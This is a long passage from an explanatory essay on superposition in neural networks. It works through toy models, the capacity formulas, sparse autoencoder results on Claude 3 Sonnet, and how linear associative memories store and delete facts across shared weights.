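The smallest case has two features and one dimension. As an antipodal pair, the features have weights 1 and −1, so h is the strength of the first minus the strength of the second. If only the first is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8. The read-outs are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU correctly turns the second into 0. If only the second is present, at 0.5, the read-outs are −0.5 and 0.5, and the ReLU again gives the correct values, 0 and 0.5. If both are present at these strengths, h = 0.3, and the model outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

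The antipodal pair causes error only when both features are present, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability p. When both are present, the error for each is the smaller of the two strengths, and the square of this averages 1/6. The expected loss from the pair is therefore p²/3. Giving the first feature the whole dimension and always guessing the average for the second would instead have an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4.

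If both features are always present, storing them as a pair gives a loss of 0.33, while dropping one gives only 0.08. If each is present a tenth of the time, the losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so the pair's loss is about a ninth as large. The losses are equal when each feature is present with probability p = 4/7, or 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the pair has the lower loss only when p is below 16%.

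This also explains why Elhage and colleagues describe a phase change. As the features become sparser, the loss of one arrangement drops below the loss of the other, and the best solution jumps from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition. To map where this happens, they varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and trained ten models at each setting. The map closely resembled the one they had calculated from the possible arrangements. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found that in part of the map the best weights change smoothly rather than jumping. He also found settings where the best solution gives two common, important features nearly the same direction.

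The ReLU makes this possible. In the linear model, any overlap between two directions adds to the loss, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is present, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues used data in which some features tended to occur together and others never did. The model tended to place features that occurred together at right angles, and to let features interfere if they never occurred together. If real networks do the same, this could help explain why the features that share a neuron are often unrelated. Poetry and dice, for example, seldom appear in the same image, so interference between them seldom causes errors.

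### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two dimensions, the toy model arranges four features in two antipodal pairs at 80% sparsity and drops the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five as the corners of a pentagon. In an idealized version, the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The two hidden units apply no nonlinear function, so they aren't strictly neurons, but we call them neurons here for convenience.

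If feature 1 is present at full strength and the others are absent, the activations are (1, 0). Feature 1 has a read-out of 1, its neighbours 2 and 5 have read-outs of 0.31 from interference, and features 3 and 4 have read-outs of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 reduces the two neighbours to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative numbers. Only feature 1 remains, at 0.69. (The trained model adjusts the lengths of its directions to make up for what the bias takes away.)

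| Present at full strength | Activations | Read-outs for features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 0.95) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

Two neighbouring features don't interfere with each other, and the model recovers both. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, it misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. The activations (0.19, 0.59) are exactly what feature 2 alone would produce at a strength of 0.62, so no read-out could tell the two cases apart.

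Of the ten possible pairs, the five neighbouring pairs work and the other five fail. But if each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, 77% of inputs have no feature present, about 20% have exactly one, and only about 2% have two or more. The layer can handle five features in two dimensions because it rarely has to handle two at once.

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, and negatively to features 3 and 4. Neuron 2 responds to every feature except feature 1. Rotating the pentagon wouldn't make either neuron monosemantic, because a neuron has zero response to a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis. No two corners of a pentagon lie on the same line through the centre, so each neuron must respond to at least four of the five features. Each feature still has its own direction,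 and a simple read-out can identify it whenever it occurs alone.

### How capacity gets divided up

A feature in the pentagon has less than a full dimension to itself, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a formula for how much. The capacity of feature i is

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The dot product of two directions, which is the sum of the products of their coordinates, measures how much they overlap. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, a feature that the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0, and each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible total.

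Training can then be seen as dividing a limited amount of capacity among features. A feature should receive more capacity as long as this reduces the loss more than giving that capacity to another feature would. If each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last, several features may end up with a fraction of a dimension each. If each increase helps more than the last, it is best to give some features a full dimension and the rest nothing, so there is no superposition.

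Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that squares its inputs and adds them up, weighting each by its importance. Which case applies depends on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. In this model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is sometimes zero and otherwise equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8 divided by the probability that it is nonzero, so sharing requires this probability to be below 60%. With a probability of 10%, the kurtosis is 18. Features above a certain importance then get a dimension each, features with less than about 12% of that importance get none, and those in between share.

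A layer in superposition can still represent a few important features separately, even if they are rare. For example, with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a full dimension no matter how sparse the features are.

Scherlis and colleagues also found that when a layer uses all of its capacity, its features fall into blocks, and features in different blocks don't interfere with each other. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, these blocks are often small, such as an antipodal pair or a pentagon. In the squaring model, one large block contains every feature that shares dimensions with others. The network's design therefore affects how many other features each feature can interfere with.

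### How many features can be present at once

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies when the toy model's read-out is guaranteed to be correct. It simplifies the task by letting each feature be either 0 or 1 and requiring only that a read-out is positive when its feature is present and zero when it is absent. It then proves exactly when some choice of biases meets this requirement for every combination of up to k features.

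The pentagon passes their test for k = 1 but fails it for k = 2, because no single bias works for every pair of features. When feature 1 is absent but both of its neighbours are present, its read-out before the bias is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the bias has to bring this down to zero. When features 1 and 3 are both present, feature 1's read-out before the bias is only 0.19, and the bias has to leave it positive.

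More dimensions help a great deal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with 50 features in 25 dimensions, using directions as close to right angles as possible, so that any two overlap by 1/7 or −1/7. With three features present, an absent feature has a read-out of at most 3/7 and a present one has at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a bias between these values always separates the two. With four, both limits are 4/7, and some combinations fail. However, the paper's illustration has six features present, and the model identifies all of them. The guarantee stops at three because it covers the worst case, where all the interference with a feature has the same sign. In most combinations, positive and negative interference partly cancel.

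Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a layer with d dimensions and well-spread feature directions can handle every combination of up to roughly √d features. If the features occur at random, it can handle almost all combinations of up to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 100 and 700, ignoring constant factors.

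So the total number of features matters much less than the number present at once, although it isn't unlimited. Elhage and colleagues estimate that if each feature is present in a fixed share of inputs, the number of features a layer can store grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions. A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles, but adding features also increases the number present at once. The limit is higher when features are rarer. By the same estimate, it rises by a factor of almost seven if each feature is present in 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%.

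### From toy models to real networks

Elhage and colleagues show that superposition occurs in at least some neural networks, but write that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition, and the mixture of polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single feature, to carry over. They are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they suspect are partly peculiar to the toy model. Their most ambitious hypothesis is that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

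One reason to expect superposition in language models is that they seem to meet the conditions for it. Many of the things a language model has learned about come up very rarely, and there are far more of these things than a layer has neurons. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example of this rarity. Language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably occur in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that make up text).

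A more serious worry is that the main toy model only stores features and reads them out, whereas a real network has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model, with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, to output the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When they trained a 40-neuron model on 100 sufficiently sparse features, it computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them. In some runs, certain neurons served a single feature while others served many, and the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Some neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others, a pattern also common in language models.

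Elhage and colleagues' evidence for superposition in real networks is that such predictions fit what researchers have observed about polysemantic neurons. This is suggestive, but rotated features and accidents of training also produce polysemantic neurons, so observing more of them wouldn't show that superposition is the cause. Even so, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models. This seems reasonable given how many rare things there are to represent.

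The toy model also assumes that features are directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that gives some reason to doubt this. Multiplying all the activations in one layer of a vision model by a constant could change the label that the model gave an image, in one case from "cougar" to "fire screen". This multiplication doesn't change the activations' direction, so it might be expected to change only how strongly the features are present. Directions could still be important, because later layers apply biases and nonlinear functions that can make strength matter too. But a direction alone may not fully specify what a layer represents.

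### What follows for storage in single neurons

If a layer uses superposition, its features don't generally each have their own neuron, but some still can. Both toy models suggest that these exceptions will most often be the important features. Finding a few neurons devoted to famous people is therefore compatible with superposition in the same layer.

In superposition, features can share neurons and still have their own directions in the activations, as the five features in the pentagon do. But removing one feature can still disrupt another. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), so setting neuron 1 to zero erases it completely. If only feature 3 is present, this also changes the activations from (−0.81, 0.59) to (0, 0.59). After the bias and the ReLU, the read-out is 0.04 for feature 3 and 0.25 for feature 2, so the model outputs mostly feature 2 instead of feature 3.

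A more careful intervention would first check the read-out for feature 1 and subtract the feature only if the read-out is positive. If at most one feature is present, this removes feature 1 without changing the others, because the read-out for feature 1 is zero when another feature occurs alone. Whether a feature is separable depends partly on which interventions are allowed, so damage to other features after a crude ablation is weak evidence that the features can't be separated.

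All of this concerns activations. The pentagon shows how a layer can represent France and four other things with two neurons, but not how the weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or whether that fact can be removed without affecting what the network has stored about Berlin. Superposition in activations therefore doesn't refute exclusive storage, component storage or functional discreteness.

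## What sparse autoencoders recover from language models

Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy model, but researchers have to find the features in a language model. Since 2023, the best-known tool for finding them has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate and much simpler network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the language model represents features in superposition, researchers hope that the directions in the dictionary are those features.

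### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations x from one place in the language model and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each entry has a reading direction e and a writing direction d, while b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of

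$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active entry, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can use the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or the third at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction.

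The penalty also distorts the strengths. If λ is 1, using the single direction at strength 5 gives a loss of 5, all from the penalty. A strength of 4.5 gives a lower loss of 4.75, with 0.25 from the error and 4.5 from the penalty. SAEs of this type therefore underestimate these strengths, a problem called shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid it by computing separately whether an entry is active and how strong it is.

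Researchers often call the dictionary's entries "features", but whether they match the model's own features is in question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls the entries "latents" instead.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAEs worked on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

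| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Templeton and colleagues tested whether latents had clear meanings by writing a description of each one and asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well it fitted the text that activated the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents chosen for their simple meanings. The descriptions fitted very well where a latent was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

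These ratings show that the bridge is usually present when the latent is active. It is harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active latent each time.

The researchers also compared latents with neurons. The residual stream receives the output of all earlier MLPs, so a latent might just duplicate a neuron from one of them. This was rare, and for 82% of the latents they sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They then had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and use those explanations to predict activations on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

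Other experiments tested what the latents do. One latent in the smallest dictionary responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, and to other errors such as dividing by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model correct code and forced this latent to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message. When they gave it faulty code and forced the latent far below zero, the model produced the output the code would have given without the bug. Raising a latent for addition made the model output 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

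These results are hard to explain if the latents are arbitrary patterns. But the experiments push activations well outside their normal range, so the effect a direction has in them may differ from its role in ordinary use.

### Representing a feature and reading it

Each latent has one direction for reading and another for writing, and the two often differ in practice, which has caused some confusion about which is the feature's true direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) argue in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature can have both. They distinguish two claims that people often conflate. Linear representation, which the toy model assumes, means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a weighted sum of the activations closely approximates its strength.

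They illustrate the difference with a feature for cats and one for happiness. Suppose the model writes cats along (1, 0) and happiness along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions overlap. If a text has a cat strength of 2 and a happiness strength of 1, the activations are (2.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high because it includes 0.6 from happiness. Reading with the weights (1, −0.75) gives the correct value of 2, because these weights are at right angles to the happiness direction. So features can overlap without interfering, provided that each feature's reading direction is at right angles to the other features' writing directions.

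With more features than dimensions, reading directions can no longer avoid everything. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to represent n features if up to k of them can be present at once. If the features only have to be represented linearly and any method of reading is allowed, an older result says that it is enough for d to grow in proportion to

$$k\log(n/k)$$

If a weighted sum has to recover every feature for every combination of k features, a d proportional to k² log n is enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that d can't be much smaller than this, since it must grow at least in proportion to

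$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(n/k)$$

Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. The quadrupling fits the limit of about √d that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found for the toy model. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each read-out, as an SAE's encoder does, wouldn't help much.

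If the roughly 300 active latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were 300 separate features, k² would be 90,000. This suggests that a language model probably can't read every possible combination of its features linearly, although the theorem leaves out constants and so can't be used to estimate the width a model needs. The model doesn't need to read every combination, because most never occur in text.

A feature may be present even if a linear probe, which reads a property from a weighted sum of the activations, can barely detect it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* analyzes two equally common on-or-off features represented in opposite directions (an antipodal pair). The best linear probe explains at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

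### Readable, used and stored

Much of the confusion about SAEs comes from conflating three claims: that a feature can be read linearly, that the network uses it, and that some part of the network stores it.

A feature can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights, because information in the input can survive random mixing. SAEs can also use many latents to represent directions that hardly affect the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that an ordinary SAE had 593 latents around a direction along which the activations varied a great deal, although replacing the activations along this direction barely changed the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had only two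 such latents.

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to show that the network uses it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt ending in "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the model correctly answered "Sacramento". They then set each active latent to zero, one at a time. The five latents whose removal most lowered the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California latent was only the 97th most active, so how strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to its importance.

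When the sentence asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers were still important, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This resembles what the Clouseau case requires, since the same content affected the output on one occasion and had very little effect on another. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

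The experiment doesn't show where the model stores the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California. It finds latents for California and for capitals, but not the weights that lead from these to Sacramento. Setting the California latent to zero affects the answer to one prompt, but the weights and the information about California stored in them stay the same for the next prompt. The SAE's dictionary does persist between prompts, but it is part of the SAE, and deleting it would not change the model's answers.

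A small example shows that even a perfect dictionary couldn't settle how a network stores things. Take two networks that each pass two input features through two layers of weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The two features share no active weights in the network on the left, but in the network on the right both pass through all four weights of the second layer (the matrix written first). The final activations are the same in both networks for every input, so an SAE trained on them would find the same latents, and intervening on those latents would have the same effects on whatever came next. Studying these activations therefore couldn't show whether a network stores the two features in separate weights.

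A direction in the activations arguably does pick out something in the weights, since researchers could permanently remove the direction for France by changing all the earlier weights so that they no longer add anything along it. But this would affect every fact about France, not just the one about Paris.

### Are the latents really the model's features?

The San Francisco latents in the table illustrate feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. This raises the question of which dictionary, if any, has the right number of latents.

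Splitting may partly reflect the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 2, while a single "red triangle" latent pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only 1.41. An SAE with enough room in its dictionary can therefore lower the penalty by adding a latent for the combination, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent activates instead of a general one in some contexts, so the general latent fails to activate where it would be expected to.

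Coarse and fine latents may still both describe something real, just as a map of a city and a map of its neighbourhoods can both be accurate. Larger dictionaries also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. In the San Francisco region of the dictionary, for example, a group of earthquake latents appeared only in the two larger SAEs. Better training can also reduce absorption: the Matryoshka SAE, in which the early parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations without the rest, cut one measure of it from 0.49 to 0.05.

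Still, splitting means that the number of latents isn't the number of features. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, note that finding 30 million latents wouldn't establish that there are 30 million features. For example, a layer with 1,000 features, all at right angles, has about 166 million combinations of three. An SAE could in principle fill a dictionary of 12 million live latents with such combinations, even without superposition.

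SAEs also miss some of what a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, and that finding all the features would take far more computing power than training the model did. A dictionary can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But the part of the residual stream that SAEs fail to reconstruct also affects the model's behaviour. In a study by Marks and colleagues of how small models make verbs agree with their subjects, removing it severely disrupted the model.

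An SAE's dictionary can't be assumed to be complete, but that is no reason to doubt the latents it does contain if interventions confirm what they do.

Results from randomized networks and SAEs are more worrying. Heap and others reported in 2025 that SAEs find interpretable features even in randomly initialized networks, which haven't learned anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test in which researchers kept an SAE's directions almost at their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures.

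Heap's result probably arises because text itself has a lot of structure, some of which survives random mixing, so an SAE can find a latent for French in a network that can't do anything with French. This doesn't make the bridge or code-error latents illusory, because they changed the output of a trained model in the expected ways. The SAEs with nearly random directions also did worse than trained ones when researchers edited a few latents to control the model's behaviour on a task. But Heap's result does mean that a high interpretability score alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a feature, let alone that it uses the feature.

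Finally, neurons may be a better unit than the case for SAEs assumes. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 latents accounted for most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and captured much less. The comparison seemed to strongly favour latents, but in 2025 Transluce, an AI research organization, reported that circuits made of neurons can also be sparse, meaning that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour.

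If Transluce is right, researchers may often be able to trace a computation without an SAE. That would weaken the practical case for SAEs and support something like regional storage. It wouldn't refute superposition, because a small set of neurons that matters for verb agreement may also matter for many other things. A neuron can also detect one thing clearly without having much effect on the model's performance. Ablating a neuron that responds to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

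### How well established is superposition in language models?

In toy models, researchers can recover more features than there are dimensions, which is the strongest kind of evidence for superposition. In a language model, the easiest place to look for such evidence is the language-model head, the last matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. The vocabulary often contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the activations have dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap.

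Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this to connect superposition with scaling, the tendency of larger models to make better predictions. If many directions spread out evenly in a space with m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Their toy model predicts that when superposition is strong, the loss from interference is also proportional to 1/m, so doubling the model's width, m, halves that loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports their finding that the losses of open language models of different widths fit this pattern. This is good evidence for the theory because nobody designed it to explain the pattern. But the evidence depends on treating each token as one feature, and the analysis didn't measure the layers between input and output, where models represent things like California and do most of their computation.

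The evidence for those layers is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched the early layers of language models for neurons that respond to two-word compounds. They found neurons that distinguished a compound from other phrases containing one of its words, but that also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons was enough to separate it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the neurons might instead be responding to combinations of finer features. The same objection applies to SAEs, since their latents could also be combinations.

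Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's "core hypotheses" in 2026, and calling it a hypothesis seems right. Language models seem to meet the conditions under which superposition arises in toy models, so it would be surprising if it didn't arise in them too. But nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes. Step 1 of the argument against localized knowledge is probably true of language models. Whether the contents also share weights (step 2) depends on how a weight matrix stores them.

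## How one weight matrix stores many facts

In the toy model with five features and two neurons, nearly every feature uses both neurons. This fits step 1 of the argument against localized knowledge, that features share neurons. But the model is a counterexample to step 2, that contents which share neurons also share the weights that store them.

### Shared neurons without shared weights

In the formula for the toy model's activations, h = Wx, the matrix W has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature:

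$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

The third column multiplies only the strength of feature 3, so it adds nothing to the activations when feature 3 is absent. The model also uses this column to read out feature 3 and no other feature. Each feature therefore has its own two weights and bias.

This is exclusive storage. Setting the third column to zero deletes feature 3 and doesn't change the output when another feature occurs alone. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the intact model misses feature 1, but the model without the third column detects it, at 0.69.

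*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats these columns, which are rank-one components, as the mechanisms of the toy model. If only one feature is present, setting every other column to zero barely changes the output.

The columns stay separate because the input has a separate number for each feature. The read-out's weights also stay separate, because its output has a separate number for each feature, even though the activations it reads are in superposition. Language models have matrices like these at their input and output, where each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights. But most of the matrices in between probably have superposition on both sides. Suppose that another layer with two neurons reads the pentagon's activations through four weights. Features 2 to 5 each activate both input neurons, so all four weights help determine what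 the layer does with each of these features.

So features share weights only if they are spread over several neurons on both sides of a matrix, not just one. Superposition makes this hard to avoid, though features at right angles can be spread out in the same way. Step 2 is probably true of most weights in a language model, but it doesn't follow from step 1 alone.

### Two facts in four weights

The simplest model of storage in shared weights is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. It stores pairs of activation patterns. The first pattern in a pair, the key, is what the layer receives, and the second, the value, is what it should produce. The weight matrix is a sum with one term for each pair:

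$$W=\sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one component that reads along the key v and writes the value u. For example, let the key for "the capital of France" be (1, 1) and the value for Paris be (2, 1). Let the key for "the capital of Germany" be (1, −1) and the value for Berlin be (1, 3). Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

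To recall a value, we multiply W by the key and divide by 2, which is the dot product of each key with itself. The table shows what happens when we set the top-left weight to zero, and when we subtract the first component instead.

| | Recalled for France | Recalled for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Top-left weight set to zero | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 3) |
| First component subtracted | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

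Setting one weight to zero damages both facts, and setting any combination of weights to zero damages the fact about Berlin. Subtracting the first component changes all four weights and deletes the fact about Paris completely, but leaves the fact about Berlin unchanged.

Step 3 of the argument is therefore true here only in the sense that neither fact has a weight to itself.

### A third fact

The two keys above are at right angles. A third fact has the key (√2, 0) for "the capital of Italy" and the value (0, √2) for Rome. Its key is as long as the other two but overlaps both. Adding this fact's component to W increases the bottom-left weight by 2, so W now has the rows (3, 1) and (6, −2).

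| | Stored value | Recalled | Recalled after subtracting the Paris component |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Germany | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Italy | (0, 1.41) | (2.12, 4.24) | (0.71, 3.54) |

Interference has made every recalled value wrong, and deletion is no longer clean. Subtracting the Paris component leaves a residue of (0, 1) for France and changes the output for Italy. (The change happens to bring Italy closer to its stored value, because the memory has lost a source of interference. But later layers that had learned to work with the old output would now receive a different one.)

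No other edit to the weights would solve the problem. The key for Italy is the sum of the keys for France and Germany divided by √2, so for any weights, the output for Italy is the sum of their outputs divided by √2. Any edit that changes the output for France but not the one for Germany therefore also changes the output for Italy.

Deleting one fact alone is hard because there are more keys than dimensions, not because the keys overlap. If the memory stored only France and Italy, we could delete France by multiplying its current output by the reading direction (0, 1) and subtracting the result from W. This direction gives 1 for France's key and 0 for Italy's, so Italy's output wouldn't change. In general, we can delete any one of up to d facts from a matrix with d inputs without changing the others, as long as no key is a linear combination of the rest.

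### Ten thousand facts in a thousand dimensions

A language model only needs the right answer to score higher than the wrong ones, so it doesn't have to recall values exactly. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that this lets a matrix store many more facts. If the keys and values are random directions and each fact has a different answer, a matrix with d inputs and d outputs can store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², ignoring logarithmic factors. If each key activated only one input neuron, the matrix could store only d facts, one per column.

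A rough calculation shows how one matrix can store many facts. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an overlap of about 0.03. Suppose a matrix stores 10,000 facts and receives the key for one of them. The component for that fact gives the right answer a score of about 1. Each of the other components changes a given answer's score by about 0.001, the product of two small overlaps. These changes have random signs, so 10,000 of them add up to only about 0.1, and the right answer almost always has the highest score.

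Subtracting one fact's component drops the score of its answer from about 1 to about 0. The scores of the other facts' right answers typically change by 0.001, far too little to matter. An exact deletion isn't generally possible because there are ten times as many keys as dimensions, but this one comes very close. All 10,000 facts use all one million weights, and the deletion changes each weight by about 1% of its typical size. In such a memory, exclusive storage fails about as badly as it can, component storage holds, and functional discreteness nearly holds.

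This example is favourable because its keys are random, whereas related facts may have more similar keys. If each key is the sum of a direction for the subject and another for the relation, the keys for "France, capital" and "France, president" overlap by about a half. Deleting the first fact from a linear memory would then disturb the second much more than it would disturb an unrelated one.

The example also shows how zeroing weights can make a fact seem to have its own small set of weights. By the same kind of rough calculation, zeroing the roughly 1,000 weights that contribute most to one fact's score would reduce that score to zero, while typically changing the scores of the other right answers by less than 0.01. But the fact's component is also spread across the other 999,000 weights, and a matrix of a million weights is too small to give each of 10,000 facts a separate set of 1,000.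 The small sets of parameters that researchers have found for single facts in language models might be misleading in the same way.

### The matrix does not determine the split

To subtract a component, one has to know which component it is, and the matrix alone doesn't settle this. The matrix that stores Paris and Berlin is also the sum of its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

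On this reading, it stores the value (3, 4) under the key (1, 0) and the value (1, −2) under the key (0, 1), up to scale. There are infinitely many other readings. If the columns of U are the values and the columns of V are the keys, then for any invertible matrix A,

$$W=UV^{\top}=(UA)(A^{-1}V^{\top})$$

and each choice of A gives a way to write W as a sum of rank-one components.

Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, picks out one split by requiring the reading directions to be at right angles to each other, and the writing directions too. For this matrix, the reading directions are about (0.97, −0.23) and (0.23, 0.97), neither of which is a key. The method also never gives more components than the matrix has rows or columns. Braun and colleagues note that it therefore couldn't find the five columns of the pentagon matrix, which has only two rows.

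The keys that the layer actually receives can determine which split to use. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the split into Paris and Berlin has only one active component at a time, while the column split has two. If they are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the column split has one active component at a time, while the Paris and Berlin split has two. The same four weights could therefore store different facts in different networks.

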